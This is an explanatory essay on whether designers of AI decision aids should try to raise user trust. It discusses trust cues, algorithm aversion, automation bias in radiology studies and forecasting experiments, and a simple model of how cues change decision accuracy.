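# Whether designers of AI interfaces should ever try to raise user trust

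## Trust, reliance and the dispute over raising them

Computer systems now advise people on decisions that people once made alone, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, how much stock a warehouse should order, or which road avoids a traffic jam. The person who receives the advice usually makes the final decision. Some people follow advice they should have checked, and others reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Researchers have studied both errors since computer-based decision aids spread in the 1980s, first in settings such as railways, nuclear power and the military, and later in work on artificial intelligence (AI). Designers have some influence over both errors, because whatever accompanies the advice, from an accuracy figure to a friendly voice, can change how readily people act on it. People disagree about whether designers should ever use that influence to increase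 trust in a system, partly because they use the word "trust" to mean different things.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output. A driver in an unfamiliar city relies on a navigation app when she follows its directions to leave the motorway. A passenger can observe this, whatever the driver feels. She may well doubt the app and take the exit anyway because she has no map.

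*Trust* is an attitude. A driver who trusts a navigation app is confident enough to be willing to rely on it and to be vulnerable if it fails, and she may stop reading the road signs. *Warrant* is the evidence that a system is reliable for a given task, set of users and conditions. For the app, this might be its record of saving time with detours in the city where she is driving, at that hour. An excellent record in her home town may provide little warrant in another city.

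Trust, reliance and warrant can each occur without the others. The same driver may trust the app completely but leave it switched off on her daily commute because she knows the way. Or the app may have an outstanding record that she has never heard of, so trust is warranted but she neither trusts the app nor relies on it.

Some philosophers object to this use of the word "trust". They reserve it for agents who can betray, and a navigation app can only break down. Mark Ryan makes roughly this objection to the European Commission's guidelines for "trustworthy AI". According to Pedeferri's summary in *In AI We Trust* (2021), Ryan argues that the guidelines wrongly assume AI has the capacity to be trusted. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the guidelines, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because, in his view, only humans can be trustworthy. In *Keep Trusting*,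 Zanotti and Schiaffonati treat his remark as a challenge to the foundations of the European rules. The objection matters for what users may feel entitled to, but it does not settle whether designers should try to raise users' confidence, since a driver's confidence in the app affects her driving whether or not it counts as trust.

### Ways of going wrong and ways of intervening

*Underreliance* is rejecting or discounting advice that a person should have followed, given the evidence for it, and *overreliance* is following advice that she should have rejected or checked. Both depend on the evidence rather than the outcome, so a driver who ignores a well-supported detour has underrelied even if she happens to get home early. Underreliance can come from *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms the human alternative. Overreliance can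 come from *automation bias*, a tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight.

A *trust cue* is any feature of an interface from which users infer that they can rely on the system, such as an accuracy figure, a hospital's logo, a human name or a confident tone. Cues matter because users never see reliability directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and both from trust and trusting behaviour. An *uninformative cue* is a trust cue that would look the same if the system were less accurate, such as an attractive colour scheme. A display of last month's error rate is informative if someone computes it honestly.

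Designers can influence what users do in several ways. A *nudge* steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding options or changing incentives much. For example, an app nudges a driver by preselecting its own route. A *boost* improves a person's own ability to judge, for instance through practice with feedback on which detours the app tends to get wrong. *Manipulation* is influence that works by some means other than giving a person good reasons, though accounts differ on what exactly makes influence manipulative. *Paternalism* is interfering with or steering a person without consent, for that person's own good. These categories overlap, since a preselected route may be paternalistic and some people would also call it manipulative.

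It also matters who is trying to influence users' trust. The *vendor* makes or sells the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that provides it to users, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software for its doctors. Either may want users to trust the system more or less than would serve those users best.

### The case for raising trust that is too low

Early researchers on decision aids worried mostly about people who trusted the machine too readily. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes users in the 1980s who accepted computer advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. But it also lists accidents, including a train accident at Baltimore, in which operators trusted their control systems too little.

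In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley distinguished two failures in how people rely on automation. They called overreliance *misuse*, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions, and they called neglect or underuse *disuse*. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, adopted both terms and wrote that misuse and disuse "can compromise safety and profitability". An operator who switches off a good warning system is choosing a worse way to make decisions, even if she thinks she is being cautious, and the harm often falls on a passenger or patient who had no say.

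The argument for raising trust also needs a premise about how people come to rely on machines. Lee and See argue that people react to machines much as they react to one another, and that they fall back on trust when a system is too complex, or its circumstances too unforeseen, for them to understand it fully. If they are right, most users cannot follow advice to understand a system before trusting it. Other things will shape their trust, such as a colleague's anecdote or the look of the screen. On this view, a designer who sees that users trust a good system too little and does nothing has failed to correct an error she could have corrected. Radiologists have discounted accurate AI findings and forecasters have rejected the better model, which suggests that users do make this error.

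Researchers in this tradition argue for appropriate trust, not as much trust as possible. The subtitle of Lee and See's paper is "Designing for Appropriate Reliance". Parasuraman and Riley add a reason for caution about raising trust, because they traced disuse commonly to false alarms, which multiply when designers pay too little attention to how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the healthy cases. In 1,000 cases it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that reacts less to the alarm has correctly noticed that it is usually false. Whether the crew should still respond depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, and the remedy may be a better alarm threshold rather than more trust.

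### The case against making trust the aim

In her 2013 TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the common view that society needs more trust. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said, citing the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff as people who trusted too much. She wants people to be intelligent about when they give trust and when they refuse it. People do this rather well in ordinary life, because they consider what they are trusting somebody to do. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Opinion polls on whether people trust teachers don't capture that sort of judgment. The same could be said of surveys on whether users trust AI.

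Her second point is that an institution cannot build people's trust for them, because trust is theirs to give. It can be competent, honest and reliable, and it can supply usable evidence that it is. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. The refund policy is an informative trust cue, since a shop with bad socks would lose money on it. A vendor would give the same kind of evidence by agreeing to pay for its system's errors, but not by only redesigning its logo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a psychological argument in the same direction, that people may not be able to will themselves to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness.

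O'Neill was speaking of people and institutions. Giacomo Zanotti, a philosopher at the Politecnico di Milano, writes specifically about AI. In a 2025 paper, he argues that responsible design, deployment and assessment should aim for trustworthiness, not actual trust. OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, sets out three arguments, some stronger than others.

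Zanotti argues first that trust is a complex psychological phenomenon, open to contextual and non-rational influences that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. This seems right, but those influences can also lower trust for bad reasons, and they still operate when a designer leaves trust alone. He next argues that some widely used strategies for fostering trust are ethically questionable. The summary's example is anthropomorphic design, which uses human-like features that involve a partial deception and raise perceived trustworthiness without improving the system itself. This is an argument against certain methods, and it doesn't apply to a designer who raises trust by publishing an honest test result.

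The remaining argument does count against the aim of raising trust. Zanotti says that trust can lead people to rely on a system without monitoring it, even though the system's risks are more than trivial and often poorly understood. The driver who trusts her app stops reading road signs and misses the one for the closed bridge. Philosophers disagree about how far trust rules out monitoring; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that rival theories relate the two in different ways. Whichever theory is right, a user who watches a system less closely is less likely to notice when it gets worse, and noticing is part of the user's role. But monitoring takes time and attention, and a doctor who rechecks everything may lose much of the system's intended benefit.

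The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. O'Neill says that she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy, and Lee and See want reliance to be appropriate. They disagree about the user who has accurate evidence and still discounts good advice. Two older experiments, both of which Mehrotra and colleagues describe, show why that case is hard to dismiss. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke found that giving people information about an expert system helped them calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In 2008 Wang and colleagues tested an aid for telling friend from foe in combat, and participants who knew how reliable it was relied on it more than those who did not. Evidence can therefore change how much people rely on a system, but sometimes it changes only their opinion of it. When that happens, defenders of raising trust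 will want to try something else, and critics will ask what they could use other than evidence.

### Warranted trust and a test for it

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020), gives a good account of the difference between trust earned by evidence and trust produced by something else. They use the word *contract* for what a user trusts the system to do, such as predict correctly, avoid discriminating by race, or keep data private. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A user trusts the system if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she sees no risk, she isn't trusting the system, so they discount experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

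They define trust as *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They use a polished visual interface as an example. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together because a project with a large budget can pay for both, so a user who trusts the model because of the interface will often happen to be right. But the interface does not make the predictions correct, and if somebody secretly made the model worse, she would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails.

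The definition leads to a three-step test. The experimenter measures users' trust, changes how trustworthy the model really is (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Merely asking users how much they trust a system cannot reveal this, because a user whose trust comes from the interface and one whose trust comes from the model's record may give the same number.

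Jacovi and colleagues allow for two sources of warranted trust. One is the system's reasoning, when the user can follow it and it matches what she already considers good reasoning. The other is the system's behaviour, known through test results, its record in use or an expert who has examined it. The second source complicates the test. Patients might trust a diagnostic system because a competent hospital audited it. If an experimenter secretly swaps in a worse model and leaves the audit certificate on the screen, the patients' trust will not change, and under the test it will count as unwarranted. Yet the patients had a good reason to rely on the certificate, which the experimenter made inaccurate. The definition requires only that changing the model could *in theory* change the trust, and here it could, through the next audit. A fair test has to let the change reach users through whatever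 source of information they rely on, which may take months with audits.

Their account also applies to distrust. If a system cannot keep its contract, a designer should want users to distrust it on that point, and an explanation that leads them to do so has succeeded. They describe a model that does no better than chance on a two-way choice, but whose errors follow a recognisable pattern. An explanation that shows the pattern lets users follow the model on one kind of case and ignore it on another, which makes the model useful even though its accuracy has not changed.

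### What a cue does to accuracy

A small model makes the trade-off exact. Take a task with two options, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and consider only the cases in which the user's first judgment and the AI's advice disagree. With two options, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right. Let *a* be the rate at which users follow the AI when it is right, and *b* the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. The final decision is correct in two situations: the AI was right and the user followed it, or the AI was wrong and the user stood firm. So

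accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Suppose that the AI is right in 70 per cent of disagreements, and that users follow it 40 per cent of the time but cannot tell when it is right. Their accuracy in these cases is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46. The table compares this starting point with four other situations.

| Situation | p | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI, no cue | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
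| Better AI, uninformative cue | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Better AI, evidence about each case | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Worse AI, no cue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Worse AI, uninformative cue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

An uninformative cue, such as a reassuring badge, raises both *a* and *b* from 0.4 to 0.6, for a gain of eight percentage points. Evidence that helps users tell good advice from bad also raises *a* to 0.6 but lowers *b* to 0.2, for a gain of twenty points. When the AI is right in only 40 per cent of disagreements, the badge leads to a loss of four points.

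The reason is easy to see when *a* and *b* both equal a single rate *r*. The formula then reduces to (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), so more reliance helps if *p* is above one half and hurts if it is below. *p* is above one half exactly when the AI is more accurate than the user over the whole set of cases, because the cases that both get right cancel out of the comparison. If an AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's, then *p* is about 0.65 for a novice who is right 75 per cent of the time and about 0.33 for an expert who is right 92 per cent of the time. A badge that makes both of them rely more on the AI therefore helps the novice and harms the expert.

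The arithmetic also partly supports those who defend raising trust. With *p* at 0.7, users who obeyed the AI every time would score 0.70, higher than the 0.66 achieved with partial evidence. With *b* at 0.2, users given evidence would do better than blind obedience only if they followed correct advice at least 66 per cent of the time. So evidence does not always produce better decisions than an uninformative push. Whether it does depends on how well people can use the evidence, which only experiments can show.

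An uninformative cue cannot vary with *p*. Suppose a vendor sells one system to four hospitals with equal numbers of disagreements, and *p* is 0.7 in three of them and 0.4 in the fourth. The vendor could truthfully report that the badge raises accuracy by five points on average, even though the fourth hospital makes worse decisions than before. If a change in patients or equipment later lowered *p* to 0.4 in the other three, the badge would reduce accuracy there too, but it would look the same on the screen.

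## Radiologists who discounted accurate AI findings

Radiologists interpret medical images for the doctors treating a patient, and software can now match them at parts of this work. They are a good group in which to study underreliance, because they are experts and because researchers can tell them how well a particular program performs. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with and without help from an AI system. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and about 60 per cent had used AI tools before.

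### An accurate system that did not help

The system was CheXpert, a research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability that a patient has each of several conditions from the image alone. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, which in this experiment meant the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers had radiologists read cases with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the clinical history added, or with both added. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four ways. They waited at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would not remember the AI's earlier output.

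Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers needed another way to decide who was really ill before they could score the readings. They asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with both the X-ray and the history, and counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 per cent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, and if the AI detected a condition that all five specialists missed, that would count as an error by the AI. The main results held when the researchers lowered the threshold, and when they kept only the cases on which the panel clearly favoured one answer.

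By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. The AI scored 0.85 on a common measure of how well a reader ranks ill patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of its output with the radiologists' own readings would have scored 0.88. The radiologists had good evidence of the AI's quality before they started. They had learned how it performed against radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. In the closing survey, only 16 per cent said they thought it was inaccurate.

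Yet the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4 per cent. Most of these radiologists thought well enough of the system, and its predictions brought their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. A designer who had measured only their trust, or only how far they moved towards the AI, would therefore have called the system a success.

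The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a condition close to zero, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a condition was absent. Someone who combines evidence correctly does not, on average, make worse decisions by getting more of it, so the radiologists must have been making some mistake when they combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

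### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with an equation that the economist David Grether developed for studying how people update their beliefs. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is

log(final odds) = *w* · log *L* + *v* · log(own odds).

The radiologist's own odds are her view before she learns the AI's prediction. *L* is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not:

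*L* = P(prediction | disease, *s*) / P(prediction | no disease, *s*).

Here *s* is the part of her own information that a radiologist considers when she interprets the prediction. If she combines the evidence perfectly, *w* and *v* both equal 1, and *s* includes everything she has seen in the case.

The paper calls it *automation neglect* when *w* is smaller than *v*, meaning she gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with her own, and *signal dependence neglect* when she leaves *s* empty and treats the AI as an independent second opinion, although both looked at the same X-ray. The best-fitting version of the model has both errors, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own.

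Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1:4, a probability of 20 per cent, and the AI's prediction is nine times as probable for a patient with the disease as for one without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the correct odds are 9:4, or 69 per cent. If she gives that evidence half the weight it deserves, she multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9, and gets 3:4, or 43 per cent. Persuading her to trust the AI more would bring her closer to the right answer.

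Now suppose the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow on the lung that the radiologist has already noticed. Given what she has seen, its prediction is only twice as probable with the disease as without it, so the correct odds of disease are 2:4, a probability of 33 per cent. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence and gives it half weight, she still says 43 per cent, which is now too high. Trusting the AI more would move her estimate further from the correct one, towards 69 per cent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would say 34 per cent in both situations, which is about right when the evidence overlaps and about half of what it should be when it doesn't.

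Overlap can also lead a radiologist to revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition and the AI gives a probability of 40 per cent. Compared with the base rate, this looks like strong evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of 6. But the radiologist may have already seen a large opacity, and for images like that the AI may usually give 80 per cent when the disease is present. In that case 40 per cent is a low reading, and she should lower her estimate. The radiologists seem to have made this mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

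Underweighting alone could not have produced this harm, because a radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still moves part of the way towards the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting the radiologists' readings by how the AI's prediction should have changed them. In about 23 per cent of readings, treating the AI as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI made accuracy worse. In another 25 per cent, it would move her in the right direction but not too far, and the AI improved accuracy substantially. In the rest, it would move her in the right direction but possibly too far, and accuracy fell slightly. These gains and losses almost cancel, which explains the flat average.

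The estimates have some weaknesses, because this part of the analysis was not registered in advance and relied on a statistical model to work out what an ideal reader would have concluded from each radiologist's reports. Results also varied between radiologists, and 48 per cent of them improved with the AI. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists on average judged it less likely, and this was where the AI helped them most. This counts against the rival explanation that radiologists only ever revise upwards because fear of being sued makes them unwilling to rule anything out.

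Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only part of their error. A trust cue that made them give more weight to every prediction would help where the AI adds new information and do harm where it repeats what they have already seen. Advocates of raising trust can point out that most participants would have matched the panel more closely if they had simply reported the AI's figure. But that is an argument for replacing the radiologist's view with the AI's, which counts the shared evidence once, rather than for keeping her view and giving the AI's more weight, which counts that evidence twice. Replacing her view would, however, discard the clinical history, and unaided radiologists did better than the AI on the cases where its predictions were uncertain.

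As the authors point out, the underweighting resembles algorithm aversion in forecasting. But the overlap problem needs a different remedy, such as information about what the AI tends to add to a radiologist's own reading, or training in how to use it.

### Recalls in Swedish breast screening

The chest X-ray experiment used old cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, followed 54,991 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial program from Lunit assessed each mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, radiologists held a consensus discussion and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the trial's first results, replacing one of the two radiologists with the program gave a cancer detection rate 4 per cent higher than that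 of two radiologists.

In a later paper, published in *Radiology* in 2025, Dembrower and colleagues analyzed the consensus discussions. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results by who had flagged the mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
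| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

A mammogram flagged by one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as one flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women whom the consensus discussion recalled, those flagged by the AI were far more likely to have cancer. Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes the radiologists as up to three times more likely to trust humans than AI, but the trial recorded reliance, not trust. It therefore does not show that the radiologists sent women with cancer home because they distrusted the AI, and the figures do not establish that they relied on it too little.

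According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the AI alone flagged 1,886 mammograms. After discussion, radiologists recalled 86 of the women, and 19 of those recalled (22 per cent) had cancer. The other 1,800 had no further tests at that point, so the 22 per cent doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. They may have missed none, but if 1 per cent of those 1,800 women had cancer, they missed 18, almost as many as they found.

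The same pattern could arise even if the radiologists treated every flag alike. They might recall any woman whose chance of cancer looked higher than 2 per cent, whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged her. Suppose the AI's flags were a few striking cases and many obvious false alarms, while a radiologist's were mostly borderline. After discussion, the radiologists would recall few of the AI's cases and find cancer in many of those recalled, but they would recall more of the radiologist's cases and find cancer in few. To detect a discount, the researchers would need to know how often cancer was present in the cases that only just missed a recall.

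There is still some reason to suspect underreliance. One radiologist alone flagged 1,858 mammograms, nearly as many as the AI, and the resulting recalls found nine cancers. The AI's flags led to a third as many recalls, which found 19. It would be surprising if a few more recalls based on the AI's flags had found no more cancers. Radiologists may also have had reasons for scepticism that had little to do with this program. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* noted that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software.

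Dembrower and colleagues wrote of "differential reliance" on AI and human flags, but acknowledged that the AI's cases might show signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years after the last one. In another Swedish trial, about 1.8 per 1,000 women had an interval cancer after ordinary screening, which would mean roughly 100 in a group the size of ScreenTrustCAD's. Even if the AI alone had flagged all of those, more than nine in ten of its 1,800 rejected flags would have appeared to be false alarms over that period. The radiologists were right to reject most of them, but may still have rejected too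 many, because a missed cancer can do much more harm than an unnecessary recall.

### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

Other experiments found radiologists relying on AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

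The study's design made the AI unusually persuasive. After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had some reason to trust the AI, so part of their apparent overreliance was a reasonable response to a misleading sample. The figures also compare only correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have graded the images without the AI.

In a newer eye-tracking study, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final test set had 60 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent. They also looked at those images slightly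 less. But when the tool marked something harmless, they cleared 39 per cent of the cases, up from 21 per cent unaided.

So a radiologist can discount an AI's warnings and still be too reassured when it gives none. The Swedish radiologists may have made the first error, and the readers in Chen's study made the second. A reassuring cue about the tool as a whole might lead radiologists to recall a few more women after a warning, but it might also make them look less carefully at unmarked images. Whether the cue did more good than harm would depend on how common and how harmful each error was.

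Experience protected readers against false AI findings more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* than in Dratsch's study. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false findings unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without the AI, but in only 23 per cent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent with or without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

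Dratsch suggested in a Radiological Society of North America press release that designers could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reaches its outputs. Both would give users better evidence. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities and still combined them badly with their own, so showing probabilities may not be enough.

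### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists use good predictions badly, a hospital can stop asking them to combine the predictions with their own judgment. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They suggest three ways to separate the roles. The AI can prepare the clinical context before the radiologist interprets the images, or the radiologist can interpret the images first and the AI can then write the report. The third way, case allocation, sends some cases to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. The AI might, for example, clear normal screening images and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

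The chest X-ray experiment gives some support to case allocation. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 for a radiologist's time. For opacities in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI's predictions helped radiologists most when it was confident that a condition was absent, but even then the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist who saw its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have them use the AI in many more cases.

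This calculation has the same limits as the experiment. It treats the panel's opinion as the truth, covers one condition at a time, and assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they read the cases in the study. In practice they might learn that the AI had already removed the easy cases and become more suspicious of the rest.

MASAI, another Swedish breast screening trial, was much larger and divided the work between AI and radiologists more cautiously. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram (Nordic Life Science, *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary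 double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Interval cancers did not increase, with 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

MASAI shows that a hospital can get more from an AI system by changing how radiologists work with it, without trying to make them trust it more. But the trial tested the triage and the marks together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the division of labour. It also did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. In ordinary practice, Ambinder and colleagues compared 24,520 screening mammograms from after radiologists who read alone got an AI tool with 21,630 from before. AuntMinnie reports no significant change in recalls or cancer detection, although a before-and-after study can miss an effect if the patients or staff also changed.

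Some radiologists and other commentators object to leaving any cases to the AI alone. Nina Kottler told Radiology Today that patients do not want AI systems to provide their care autonomously, and that the aim should be to make collaboration work better. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary, calls for AI teammates in medicine instead of AI doctors. It accepts that one autonomous program reaches 99.9 per cent sensitivity in chest X-ray screening but argues that real deployments still reveal fundamental limitations. Kottler's objection is harder to answer with accuracy figures, since patients may want a doctor to be responsible for their diagnosis even when the software is better at diagnosing.

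Case allocation lets the hospital, rather than each radiologist, decide when to trust the AI. A radiologist has to make that judgment for every patient, often within a few minutes, while a hospital can make it once for a whole class of cases, using test results from its own patients, and can change the rule when the results change. But no radiologist looks at the cases the AI clears, so nobody would notice if it began to miss cancers. The hospital would need radiologists to read a random sample of those cases and follow up on their findings.

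## Forecasters who rejected the better model

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before anyone could consult an AI system. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which people and statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the rules did better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies on health and behaviour and found the rules about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Meehl allowed for exceptions. For example, somebody who knows that a man has just broken his leg should overrule a formula that predicts he will go to the cinema tonight.

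Many professionals make little use of such formulas. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, of whom 31 per cent used algorithms (here, any formulas or rules that turn evidence into a forecast) to make clinical predictions. It also cites a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom used no algorithm or gave it too little weight. Surveys like these cannot show why people avoid algorithms, since a psychologist may have no tested formula for her patients. The same three researchers had already run experiments to look for a reason.

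### What people chose after seeing the model err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play a business school admissions officer. Participants saw real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model for the same task from the same kind of data.

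The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Another made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's, with the true results. A third made forecasts and saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, with one choice covering all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

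Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model. People who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecasts. Across five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In all four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had seen both sets of forecasts chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model do better, the difference remained clear in three experiments but could have been due to chance in the fourth.

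The choice cost participants a lot relative to the sums involved. In the admissions task, the model's forecasts were worth an average of $1.78 per person, while the participants' own were worth $1.38. When participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, they made nearly twice as much error as the model. In the larger of two experiments, relying on their own forecasts cut their expected bonus from 49 cents to 30.

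Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. In the admissions task, confidence in the model was a little above 3 among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.5 among those who had. Their confidence in themselves was between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group, whether or not they had seen their own mistakes. People who were equally confident in both mostly chose themselves.

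Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. If true percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, answering "50" for every applicant gives an average error of 25. The model was off by about 23, so people who watched it learned that it was only slightly better than a constant guess. Their mistake was to stay almost as confident in themselves, even though their own forecasts were off by about 27, which is worse than a constant guess.

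Wanting to make the forecasts themselves doesn't fully explain why people rejected the model. In one experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, and they were again less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform. People seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own, although that comparison is between separate experiments.

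### Letting people adjust the forecast

In the later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues tried to get people to use an imperfect model. Participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and everyone learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could alter them within limits. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

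| Changes the user could make | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: none | 32% | – |
| Laboratory: any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Laboratory: up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.7 |
| Online: none | 47% | – |
| Online: up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.0 |
| Online: up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.6 |
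| Online: up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.3 |

In both experiments, every group that could change the model's forecasts had smaller average errors and earned more than the group that could not. This was because more people in those groups used the model, and people who used it did better, not because of the changes themselves. A further laboratory group saw each of the model's forecasts and could change it as much as they liked. They moved it by about 8 percentiles on average and were also more accurate than the people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all.

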